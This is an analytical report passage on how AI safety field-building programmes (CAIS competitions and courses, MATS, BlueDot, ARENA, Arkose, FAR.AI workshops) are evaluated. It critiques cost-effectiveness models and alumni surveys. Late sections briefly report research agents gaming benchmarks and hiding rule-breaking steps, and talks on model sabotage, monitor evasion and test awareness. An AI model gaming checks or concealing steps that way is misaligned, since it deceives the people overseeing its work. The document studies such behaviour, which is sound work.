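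Pavel Pleskov, apparently another winner, wrote a paper with the organisers on trojans that are hard to detect. This is the clearest sign that taking part led to further research, though the paper describes the method behind the competition's own networks, so the collaboration may have started before the contest ended. The paper is not misalignment-relevant on a strict reading, and would count on a generous one only if the planted trojans were meant to represent goals that a system might hide by itself.

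The Oxford authors and the Purdue-Rutgers team already worked on the subject of their prize, and IUB probably did too. At least two people from Oxford went on to publish work relevant to misalignment, but they had started before the workshop. The organisers' summary of the 2022 challenge gives the results but not what any entrant did next. These few cases cover only some of the winners, so they cannot show what share of entrants moved into alignment research.

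Winners are also a poor sample for judging whether competitions bring newcomers into safety research. Judges reward the best work, which tends to come from people who have studied a subject for a long time, so a prize list will contain few newcomers even if a competition attracts many. A list of winners would omit an engineer who finished fortieth, read the passage about treacherous turns and applied for a safety job two years later, even though she would be a success for the strategy.

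The 123 teams that registered for the 2022 challenge but submitted nothing could serve as a comparison group, since they were also interested enough to sign up. Suppose that 7 of the 70 active teams (10%) and 6 of the other 123 (5%) later published on misalignment. The active teams' rate would be double, but with groups this small, a gap at least as large would arise by chance about one time in five. The active teams were probably also more capable and more interested from the beginning.

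A larger study could combine several years of competitions and workshops and check what each participant had published beforehand. It would need the organisers' help, because most entrants are publicly known only by a team name, if at all.

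## The Center for AI Safety's estimate of what its programmes achieved

CAIS has estimates of its programmes' effects rather than records of what participants went on to study. In 2023 it commissioned models of how much research each programme would add for the money, and published the code so that other people could change the assumptions. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the Trojan Detection Challenge and the social and workshop at NeurIPS 2022. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers ML Safety Scholars and three other student programmes. The modellers evaluated each programme as if it had not yet taken place, so the results are forecasts, even for events that were long over.

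### What a QARY is

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of research (2,000 hours) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist does the work now, at peak productivity, stays in the AI profession, and studies something as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness. The modellers adjust the value of research that differs from this standard. For example, an hour on a topic with a relevance of 10 counts as ten hours on adversarial robustness.

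For each participant the calculation is:

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

Here s is a weight for the participant's job and a is their ability. The other five quantities can change with t, the number of years since the programme: the share of a full working year spent on research (h), the relevance of the topic (r), productivity compared with the person's peak (p), the discount for later work (d), and the probability that the person is still in AI (k). The integral adds up the product of these five over 60 years. The modellers calculate the result with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's counterfactual effect.

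Most of these terms are 1 in their simplest example. A programme spends $100,000 on 100 average researchers, who would otherwise work for 60 years on topics with a relevance of 0. The programme gives each of them a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. The expected gain is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per participant, or 60 in total, which is 600 QARYs per $1 million.

The same 60 QARYs could come from one researcher who switches for life, or from a hundred who each spend 20 hours a year on robustness. The single researcher might become an expert, but 20 hours a year is hardly enough to keep up with the literature. Everyone who switches in this example also goes into adversarial robustness, and most of that research fails the test for misalignment-relevant work. A programme can therefore score highly without moving anyone to research on unintended goals.

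### Building up the estimates

The modellers began with the number of participants each budget would pay for and kept the example's assumptions about what each participant would do. They then introduced more realistic assumptions, one group at a time. The table shows the estimated QARYs after each step.

| Step | Social | Workshop | Trojan challenge | ML Safety Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 180 | 340 | 120 | 64 |
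| Job types | 400 | 710 | 45 | 90 |
| Ability and relevance | 2,100 | 5,200 | 360 | 340 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 150 | 360 | 26 | 6.4 |

A reader who ran the code found that it assumed on average about 310 people at the social, 590 at the workshop and 210 in the challenge. The model sets the number of contenders for prize money at the point where the average award per contender is just enough to attract that many.

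The modellers weighted people by job type, counting a research scientist as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. Doctoral students count as about 0.67 once they graduate, because some of them will become scientists or professors. The weighting more than doubled the estimate for the social, where the modellers expected many professors, and cut the estimate for the challenge by more than half, because they expected many of its entrants to be engineers. For the Scholars, they also had to estimate how many undergraduates would pursue safety seriously, get into a leading doctoral programme and find a research job.

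The third step raised every estimate by a factor of about 4 to 8. CAIS gave adversarial robustness a relevance of 1, trojan research 10 and research on power aversion 100. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside rated the same three problems from one to three. They gave all three the same scores for importance and tractability, and put them one point apart on neglectedness. Someone who accepted those ratings could easily reject a hundredfold difference in value.

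The last step divided the estimates for the three professional programmes by about 14 and the estimate for the Scholars by more than 50. Most of that reduction came from discounting later research by 20% a year.

A rough hand calculation reproduces the social's figure. Weighted by job, its 310 attendees are equivalent to about 680 research scientists. In the model, the average relevance of their work rises by about 0.0515 for 60 years, which gives 680 × 0.0515 × 60, or about 2,100 QARYs. Dividing by 14 gives about 150.

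### Why the social comes first and the course last

The final estimates are below, with two baselines that CAIS used for comparison. In each baseline, a funder pays a talented researcher to work on trojans instead of something with a relevance of 0.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
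| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Baseline: a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

The social's score is about 74 times the challenge's, and nearly all of this gap comes from cost and seniority. The social cost about $15 per participant and the challenge about $300, a factor of 20. The estimate also gives the average participant in the social about seven times as much weight, because some were professors. Together these factors would make the social's score about 140 times as high, but the assumed effect on each person's research was about half as large for the social, which reduces the ratio to about 70.

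The social did well because it was cheap and professors came to it. A professor who stayed for six minutes counts as an attendee with a weight of 10. The modellers did not conclude that CAIS should spend its whole budget on socials, since ten times the money would not attract ten times as many people. They also found the estimate for the social less stable than the others, because a rise in labour costs could use up the $2,600 left for the event.

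ML Safety Scholars comes last partly because it cost more than $5,000 per graduate, few undergraduates become professional researchers, and those who do start years later. But the modellers thought the main reason was that the course would change the relevance of students' later research only slightly. This fits Woodside's finding that most students were already interested in AI safety when they applied.

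The participants' youth alone does not explain the Scholars programme's low score, because stipends for undergraduates who already had an opportunity to do safety research were estimated at 340 QARYs per $1 million, 18 times the Scholars figure. The modellers noted that CAIS had since replaced the Scholars programme with Introduction to ML Safety. They expected the replacement to be more cost-effective but did not estimate by how much.

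The results per person are hard to believe. The estimates are about 0.5 QARYs per attendee for a two-hour social and about 0.1 per graduate for the Scholars programme. The ratio follows from the model's weights and discount, but it implies that two hours of socialising did five times as much good per person as a summer of lectures, assignments and discussion about AI risk.

### How the baselines work

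Several readers were puzzled that one year's funding for one scientist could produce 84 years of research. The modellers assume that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which multiply to give 100 years. Discounting within the year and a small productivity adjustment reduce this to 84. They assume that a doctoral student has the same ability and topic but a job weight of 0.1, about half the productivity and five years of work, much of it discounted, which gives 8.7 years.

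One reader looked in the code for the scientist's tenfold ability, found ability set to 1 in every parameter file, and asked where the factor of ten came from. If the scientist were of average ability, the baseline would fall to about 8 QARYs and every professional programme would compare more favourably with it.

Another assumption that favours the programmes is that the benefit of funding a scientist stops when the money does, while the benefit of the social lasts for the rest of the attendees' careers. It seems odd that a conversation would influence someone's research for decades when a full year of paid trojan research has no effect on what the same person does next. If half of the scientist's later work stayed on trojans, the baseline would roughly triple and overtake the challenge.

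### How much change of topic the models assume

The modellers thought that, without the challenge, half of the research by participating scientists, professors and doctoral students would have been on trojans. They gave trojan research a relevance of 10 and the other half 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They then assumed that taking part would shift 2% of these people's research to trojans, which raises the average to 0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10, or about 5.15. Half of that 2% would have been on trojans already, so only about 1% of the research changes topic. The modellers did not expect engineers to change what they worked on after the challenge.

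The organisers did not measure the 2%. Even if the figure is correct, it could lead to no misalignment research if everyone who moves goes to work on trojans.

To estimate the workshop's effect, CAIS asked people who had helped to run such events. Oliver Zhang, who had given the project high-level guidance, explained the method in reply to a question on LessWrong. The organisers treated the workshop as about 107 papers with separate sets of authors. They guessed that without the workshop, about 3% of these papers would have been on topics with a relevance of 100, 30% on topics with a relevance of 10, 30% on topics with a relevance of 1, and most of the rest on topics with a relevance of 0.1.

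They then guessed how many extra relevant papers the workshop would produce:

| Relevance of topic | Expected papers | Chance that the workshop caused them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 0.15 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the other three in its row, and the column adds up to 9.45. That is about 0.09 per paper across 107 papers, close to the challenge's gain of 0.1. More than half of the total comes from the top row, a one-in-twenty chance of a single paper on something like power aversion. If the organisers had guessed one in two hundred instead, the total would have been about 5.

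The estimated benefit of the social seems to depend on a similarly unlikely outcome. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised that the social could increase attendees' average relevance by a quarter, from 0.206 to 0.2574 in the model. The reader traced the increase to a line of code that adds 0.2 × 3 to 0.2 × 100 and divides the total, 20.6, by 400 attendees. The reader guessed that 103 people were each supposed to gain 0.2, and asked where the number came from. The reader also noted that expected attendance in the model was only about 312, so one of the figures seemed to be wrong.

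The 0.2 × 100 in that line could also represent a one-in-five chance that a single attendee moves permanently to a topic such as power aversion, which CAIS gives a relevance of 100. On that reading, this chance accounts for 97% of the social's benefit, and the highest score in the comparison depends on a switch that probably did not happen.

For all of these figures, CAIS assumed very little movement between fields and multiplied it by large weights for topic and seniority. For the social, it then divided the result by a very small cost, so 29,000 QARYs per $1 million doesn't imply that the social brought a noticeable number of people into alignment research.

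### Filan's objection

Zhang was answering a question from Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher. Filan wrote that the estimates for the social and the workshop seemed to depend heavily on how many conversions the events produced, and that he could not find an explanation of those numbers.

After Zhang described the organisers' guesses, Filan still had little sense of where they came from or why the organisers believed them. He thought this was fine for an organisation that wanted to turn its intuitions into decisions, but that it gave other people little beyond those intuitions.

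Zhang had conceded that the process was far from perfect, and said that in future CAIS would want to survey participants before and after a programme. He accepted that better methods might give inconsistent results. But he argued that conversions had little effect on the ranking, because the assumed effects on relevance differed between programmes by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and seniority by about 7. He linked to a chart in which the programmes kept the same order when the conversion rate changed.

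Filan replied that the order stayed the same because the chart changed the rate for every programme by the same amount. If workshops produced a hundred times as many conversions as socials, the order would have to change. He accepted that a difference of only a factor of 2 would answer his objection, but saw no reason to assume it. He was more sceptical about the other estimates because CAIS was more confident about the effect on engineers in the challenge and had estimated that effect quite differently.

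Filan was right about this. Zhang's factor of 2 is one of the organisers' guesses, so it can't show that the ranking would hold if they had guessed badly. A workshop for which authors spend weeks on a paper could easily have 20 times the effect of a two-hour social, which would put the workshop ahead.

The modellers acknowledged in a footnote to *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* that asking practitioners was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. Elsewhere they described most of their assumptions as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and calculated that the final answer could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance.

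The results for the challenge and the workshop changed much less when the Center varied less disputed assumptions, such as wages and the mix of senior and junior people. The small effect of higher wages is reassuring, but few critics were worried about that assumption.

### A tenth of the shift, or none

The social is the simplest programme to recompute because attendees do no research at the event, so all the estimated benefit comes from what they study later. If the shift in relevance were about 0.005, a tenth of what CAIS assumed, the benefit would be 15 QARYs, or 2,900 QARYs per $1 million, and with no shift it would be zero.

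If the shift were a tenth of what CAIS assumed, the social would still beat the scientist baseline by a factor of 17. The two are level only when the shift is about 170 times smaller than CAIS assumed. If the code is correctly read as assuming a one-in-five chance of one conversion, the chance at that point would be less than one in 800. Even a very small effect would therefore make a social worth $5,200.

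The social was so cheap that even a small chance of a good result could justify it. This is a better argument for the event than its place in the table, and the organisers did not need a model to see it. But the same reasoning would justify almost any cheap gathering attended by professors, whether it covered trojans, deception or no particular subject, so it gives no reason to prefer recruiting through familiar problems.

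The other programmes have less room for error. If the shift were a tenth of what CAIS assumed, the workshop would produce about 330 QARYs per $1 million, still above the scientist baseline of 170. The challenge would produce around 39, plus any value the entries had as research, since entrants spent a short time on trojans whether or not they continued. The challenge drops below the baseline once the shift is less than about half the assumed size.

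A programme could also have a negative effect. A professor who found the people at a safety social strange or self-important might discourage students from the subject for years, and that effect would carry a weight of 10.

### What the weights imply about the choice of problem

CAIS also modelled two programmes that it had not run. One was a version of the workshop with $75,000 less in prizes. It would have cost $35,000 and produced 250 QARYs, compared with 360 for the original, so by this estimate more than two thirds of the workshop's benefit did not depend on most of the prize money.

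The other was a prize for research on power aversion. It had the same design as the trojan challenge but offered $15,000 less in awards. The modellers again assumed that 2% of contenders would shift, this time to a topic with a relevance of 100. The prize cost $50,000 and produced 490 QARYs, or 9,900 per $1 million, about 25 times the trojan challenge's score.

By CAIS's own weights, a contest on a misalignment problem is a better choice than a trojan contest unless the problem is extremely unpopular. A power-aversion prize might attract far fewer entrants, because power aversion has no established tests and few researchers know how to begin. But if the benefit is proportional to the number of entrants, a prize with a tenth as many would still produce 49 QARYs, nearly twice as many as the trojan challenge.

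That conclusion depends on a judgement that power-seeking is ten times as relevant as trojans. If the two topics were weighted equally and the trojan contest drew ten times as many people, it would win easily. The models therefore cannot settle which way of recruiting is better, but anyone who cites CAIS's figures in support of trojan contests should also accept what those figures imply about contests on power-seeking.

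### The discount on later research

In the models, research loses 20% of its value for each year that passes before somebody does it, so its value halves about every three years. The modellers argued that new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, and that a person who joins when there are three researchers can influence the direction more than one who joins when there are 300. They suggested that interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier, and considered even 30% plausible.

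If a student starts research five years after a course, their first year's work is worth 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, times as much as the same work today. The table shows the effect of this discounting on a 30-year career, measured in years of present-day research. It leaves out changes in productivity and the chance of leaving the field.

| Yearly discount | Career starts now | Career starts in five years |
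|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.05 |

At the default rate, the student's career is worth a third as much as one that starts immediately, and at 30% it is worth a sixth as much. So small disagreements about the rate can change whether a course for undergraduates looks worthwhile.

Without the discount, the Scholars programme would still rank below the challenge, but by much less. Before adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI and the passage of time, the programme came to 1,000 QARYs per $1 million and the challenge to 5,500. The adjustments widened the gap from a factor of about 5 to about 20.

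Some people would reverse the discount and value later research more, because they think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than anyone had in 2023. If research becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of work today is worth only 0.23 of a year of work done eight years from now, compared with six years under CAIS's assumption. Eight years is roughly how long a student two years from graduating would take to finish a doctorate. The modellers agreed that work on deception and power-seeking would become more relevant as AI agents improved, but thought enough could already be done to justify their rate.

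If faster progress in AI brings dangerous systems sooner, research that begins in five years may come too late to influence how developers build them, which is a reason to discount it more. But faster progress also gives researchers earlier access to systems that deceive people or game their rewards, so a newcomer may learn more from a month of experiments than in 2022. For undergraduates the first effect is probably stronger, because better models do not help someone who has not started research.

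### When AI systems do the research

The modellers in 2023 did not consider that AI systems might do some of the research their programmes were meant to supply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave such research to agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in smaller models, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour and received scores on several benchmarks. It repeated this for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

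For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

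Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the models, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, the budget of the Trojan Detection Challenge would pay for about 16,000 hours of agent time.

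Like the tasks that the familiar-problem strategy offers newcomers, these have a known fault, a public benchmark and a score to beat. An undergraduate who took the Scholars course in 2022 and needed five years to begin research would start in 2027, when agents might already do this part of the job more cheaply.

Suppose, for illustration, that automation made human work of this kind worthless from 2030. At CAIS's 20% discount, a researcher who changed topic in 2022 would keep about 83% of their career's modelled value, because most of that value came in the first few years. The student who started in 2027 would keep about 49%. Automation would therefore widen the gap that the discount already creates between professionals and students.

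That reasoning doesn't apply to all alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers might then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't. Even in Chen and colleagues' study, where the problems had benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked, monitoring caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others concealed steps that broke the rules.

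Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that agents had also outperformed human researchers on a more open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Agents' abilities are changing, so it is risky to plan a career around what they can't do now. But somebody still has to decide what a benchmark should measure and notice when a high score is meaningless. People who can do that may become more valuable as agents produce more research to judge, which would justify a low discount on their later work, or none.

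A single yearly discount rate for everybody hides this difference. The discount on students' later research should probably be more than 20% a year if a programme taught them to raise a score on somebody else's benchmark, and could reasonably be less if it taught them to recognise a misleading benchmark. By that standard, the Scholars' weekly exercise of finding an unacknowledged weakness in a paper may have been worth more than the programming assignments.

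## How the results compare with programmes that recruit for alignment directly

CAIS had to guess how many people its programmes would move into the field. Some programmes that recruit openly for alignment have followed up with their alumni and found that a large share work on AI safety. But their organisers mostly chose people who already wanted to do this work, so the share might be high even if the programmes changed nobody's plans.

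### MATS

MATS pairs people who want to do alignment research with experienced mentors. In summer 2026, it offered fellows 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing alone came to $27,000 a person, about five times what CAIS estimated it spent per graduate of ML Safety Scholars. MATS shortened the autumn programme to ten weeks as part of a move to three programmes a year. It now provides $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month of computing, or about $30,000 over the ten weeks.

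About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and roughly 120 received offers, one for every 18 applicants. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS explains how this worked. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and the rest received scores. On the track for empirical research, the formula was:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

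MATS first multiplied the research-skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted to join, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with 80 on all three measures would score 80 overall with directly relevant experience but 64 with distant experience. The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors. This weighting is a sensible way to find people who will get a lot done in 12 weeks, but it works against researchers from other parts of machine learning, whom the ML safety competitions hoped to attract.

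In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the two groups together as 78%, or 56 people. One person was working on AI capabilities.

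The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in total. If none of the 85 who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys. "Independent research" may cover anything from a funded project to a gap between jobs. One alumnus tried living on short-term grants but found it too stressful.

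MATS is one of the few programmes that have asked alumni what would have happened without it. Among those who answered about their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. But "possibly" is weak evidence, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Thirty per cent of alumni would have taken part without any stipend.

A few answers suggest larger effects. One respondent said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, though they were unsure whether this was a good thing. Another wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. If that is true, it could matter more than everything else in the survey, since Apollo has since hired other people. In the 78% figure, its founders count the same as anyone else with a job in the field.

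More recently, MATS has claimed that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. It doesn't explain in the announcement how it counted them, and "security" could include protecting computers from ordinary hackers. A survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies, but the text and table in the published analysis disagree. The text gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more in each cohort, while the lowest figure for any cohort in the table is 83%. The analysis describes the answers as evidence about the upper bound of MATS's impact, because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

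### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in which small groups discuss set readings. People in the field sometimes repeat the claim that 37% of its 2022 alignment students went on to work full-time in AI safety. The figure comes from its own *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, which explains the method.

BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. From the application forms, it judged that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. About two years later, BlueDot searched online for signs that each person was doing work motivated by AI safety, and sent out a survey. It found 123 people working more or less full-time in the field, or 36% of the 342 (BlueDot reports 37%).

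This is a better method than a survey alone, because it also counts people who ignore the survey. But "motivated by AI safety" is much broader than misalignment-relevant work and could include someone in AI policy. BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it did not know who was attending the sessions or doing the readings, so some of the 123 may have accepted a place and barely taken the course.

The most useful part of the analysis covers the 105 people who joined the field after enrolling. BlueDot compared their careers with the plans on their application forms. Eighty-five already had tentative plans to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned to do something else or had no plans, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

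The course plausibly converted 20 people, about 6% of the students, which is about a sixth of the headline figure. The whole course cost around £150,000, or £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 would be very cheap for a lasting change of career. If the course also brought each of the other 85 newcomers into the field six months earlier, it added about 42 years of work, roughly what 20 people do in two years.

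These estimates still rest on BlueDot's opinion of what people would have done otherwise. The 20 were at least curious about alignment, since they had applied for a course on it, and ChatGPT came out before the follow-up and made many people more interested in AI. BlueDot could have checked its guess by looking up the 108 applicants who didn't get a place. It would also help to know how many of the 342 students started with no interest in a safety career. The 20 would be a third of that group if it numbered 60, but only a tenth if it numbered 200.

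### ARENA

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills needed for safety research, including interpretability, reinforcement learning and testing language models. Much of this resembles what CAIS taught the Scholars, but unlike CAIS, ARENA chooses people partly by how likely they are to work on safety, since the same skills are useful for building more powerful AI. It advertises mainly where readers already know something about the subject.

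The course that ended in June 2026 had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished it. Eight of the 26 came from AI safety jobs, independent research or other safety programmes. On the last day, six had a full-time safety job due to start within four months, six were in the middle of a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one had no plans to apply. The first three groups make up 77% of the class, almost the same as the MATS figure, but only the first group had a safety job lined up.

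All six of those jobs were settled before the course began. Two of the hiring processes came about because the participants were at ARENA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", but neither person had been hired by the last day, so the course had not yet led to any jobs.

Judging a five-week course by participants' job status on its final afternoon is harsh, because some of those applying have probably found jobs since. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them also rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. An earlier edition, ARENA 4.0, had a clearer immediate result. Of its 33 participants, four moved straight into safety roles and another 24 were actively pursuing them, while two turned against the idea. ARENA paid no stipends, so these participants gave up several weeks without pay.

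One participant in 2026 said the main benefit was structure and motivation, because they could have taught themselves the material almost as fast. There is a little evidence that many others wouldn't have managed it. In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, participants in a part-time course based on ARENA's curriculum put their chance of finishing it alone at 42% on average. There were only 19 of them, and finishing a curriculum is far short of changing career, but they were at least estimating what would have happened without the course.

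### The figures side by side

| Programme | Outcome | Count | Response rate | Time since programme | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | Working on alignment, employed or independent | 56 of 72 (78%) | 46% | About 6 months to 2 years | None |
| MATS, graduates before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security | 80%, no count given | Not given | Varies | None |
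| BlueDot Impact, 2022 | Working roughly full-time on AI safety | 123 of 342 (36%) | Not given for survey; BlueDot looked everyone up | About 2 years | None |
| ARENA 4.0 | Moved straight into a safety role | 4 of 33 (12%) | Not given | Little or none | None |
| ARENA 8.0 | Had a full-time safety job lined up | 6 of 26 (23%), all before the course | 100% | None | None |

The programmes calculate these percentages differently, so they shouldn't be ranked by them. BlueDot divides by everyone it offered a place, MATS by the minority who replied, and ARENA by those who finished. If MATS counted non-respondents as failures, its 78% would fall to 36%, the same as for a course that costs a small fraction as much.

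ML Safety Scholars has no equivalent row because its exit survey covered opinions and plans instead. The table is therefore not evidence that the Scholars did worse than BlueDot's students. The two groups may also overlap, since nearly three in ten of the Scholars had already taken BlueDot's course or something similar.

### Why a high placement rate says little

A placement rate counts both people who would have entered the field anyway and people who entered because of the programme. An organiser can raise it by selecting more of the first group. If ARENA had admitted only people who already had job offers in the field, its placement rate would have been 100% even though it had no effect on who entered.

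A programme can still make a difference to participants who are already committed to alignment. Someone may care a great deal about misalignment but lack a mentor, a publication or any idea whom to ask for a job, and MATS might be what gets that person into the field. The 80% figure is therefore compatible with a very large effect or almost none.

The table uses invented numbers to compare an expensive fellowship with a cheap contest. The two cases differ only in how many people would have moved into alignment research anyway.

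| | Fellowship | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost | $4 million | $500,000 |
| Later work on misalignment | 80 (80%) | 30 (3%) |
| **Case 1:** would have done so anyway | 70 | 10 |
| Moved by the programme | 10 | 20 |
| Moves per $1 million | 2.5 | 40 |
| **Case 2:** would have done so anyway | 30 | 28 |
| Moved by the programme | 50 | 2 |
| Moves per $1 million | 12.5 | 4 |

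In the first case, the contest causes 16 times as many moves per dollar as the fellowship, even though 97% of its entrants never work on misalignment. In the second, almost everyone who moved after the contest would have done so anyway, and the fellowship causes three times as many moves per dollar as the contest. An organiser who knew only the 80% and 3% figures could not tell which case they were in.

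The fellowship spends 80 times as much per person as the contest. Even in the second case, the contest would match the fellowship if it moved six or seven of its 1,000 entrants. But when about 30 people out of 1,000 move, chance alone can easily change the number by five in either direction. A contest could therefore be as good a use of money as a strong fellowship, and neither its critics nor its supporters would be able to show whether it had worked.

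Moves into alignment research also differ in value. The third row might count both someone who takes a full-time job researching deception for ten years and someone who writes one paper on it after a contest. The fellows had months of practice with a mentor, which should make them more useful at first.

Even the number of people a programme moved can overstate what the field gained. Suppose a MATS graduate gets a laboratory's only opening ahead of an applicant who would have done the job almost as well. MATS changed the graduate's career, but the field gained only the difference between their work, plus whatever the other applicant does instead. One MATS alumnus, after years of applying for safety jobs, had begun to doubt that being hired would make much difference. This objection applies less to founders of new organisations, who create jobs, and to researchers who switch topic in a university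 post they already hold. The familiar-problem strategy is aimed mainly at these researchers.

### Approaching established researchers openly

MATS, BlueDot and ARENA mostly admit students and career changers. Arkose, a small nonprofit, sought out experienced machine learning professionals, much as Gates had done in 2022. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-on-one calls with 311 of them. Its staff explained the catastrophic risks, described how safety research connected to each person's expertise, and suggested jobs or funding. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and Arkose arranged 179 of them by emailing people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

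Only 2.3% of the people Arkose invited responded, so those who agreed to talk were unusual in some way. Just over half of the people who had a call gave feedback right afterwards, and 78% of these said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. They had had little time to act, so their answers are better evidence of intentions than of involvement. Arkose asked again after six months and reported that people had taken various concrete steps, but it kept individual cases private.

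In *Arkose may be closing, but you can help*, Arkose wrote that bringing a senior researcher into the field one to three months sooner would be a great outcome. Its funding proposal put the cost at about $1,000 per call. If 41% of calls gained two months, a year of earlier involvement would cost roughly $15,000, which is little for a professor's time. Funders were not persuaded, and Arkose closed in 2025. Arkose received almost no explanation, but guessed that funders might have worried that a poor first conversation would put senior people off.

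FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops are closer in form to the workshop CAIS ran in 2022. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, FAR.AI aims to help top machine learning researchers and practitioners understand the possible risks of advanced AI and what might be done about them. *Past Events* lists eight workshops from February 2023 to July 2026, at least four of them timed to coincide with a major machine learning conference.

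Eighty people attended the first workshop, in San Francisco. Attendance was 160 at *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), over 150 at *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), over 300 in San Diego and more than 200 at *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. The five events had at least 890 attendances in total, but the number of different people is lower, perhaps much lower, because regulars in a small field go to most of its meetings.

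*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* describes talks that openly discussed misalignment. Sam Bowman of Anthropic went through a 60-page report on how one of the company's models might sabotage its work. Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK AI Security Institute described tests in which one model monitored another that was trying to do harm, and some attacks still got through. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research presented evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

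Other talks covered privacy, faulty benchmarks and why language models make things up, which mainstream researchers might study anyway. A programme can therefore combine familiar problems with open discussion of misalignment and still attract hundreds of people. This is evidence against the fear in 2021 that talking plainly about advanced AI would drive people away, though the subject had become far more respectable by 2025.

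The workshops' effect on anyone's research is much less clear. Among FAR.AI's published testimonials, Anca Dragan calls the series her "go-to event in alignment", but she directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and didn't need to be recruited to the field. Lim (2026), a self-described newcomer, had also entered AI safety before attending the London event, through a fellowship in Cambridge, and recalls in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that the bar to attend was higher than expected. FAR.AI's event pages give attendance and summarise the talks but don't report what attendees worked on afterwards, so the open workshops' effect on research is as poorly documented as that of the discreet ones.

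### How people describe their way in

Lim's route was a fellowship followed by a workshop. A MATS respondent ranked the programme as the most significant event of their life "besides reading the sequences", a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that many people in AI safety have read. Another had since gone through ARENA and wished they could have waited a year to attend MATS with the extra skills. Each of these people had several influences, and every programme they attended could fairly count them as a success. Adding up the alumni of BlueDot, ARENA and MATS would count some people three times.

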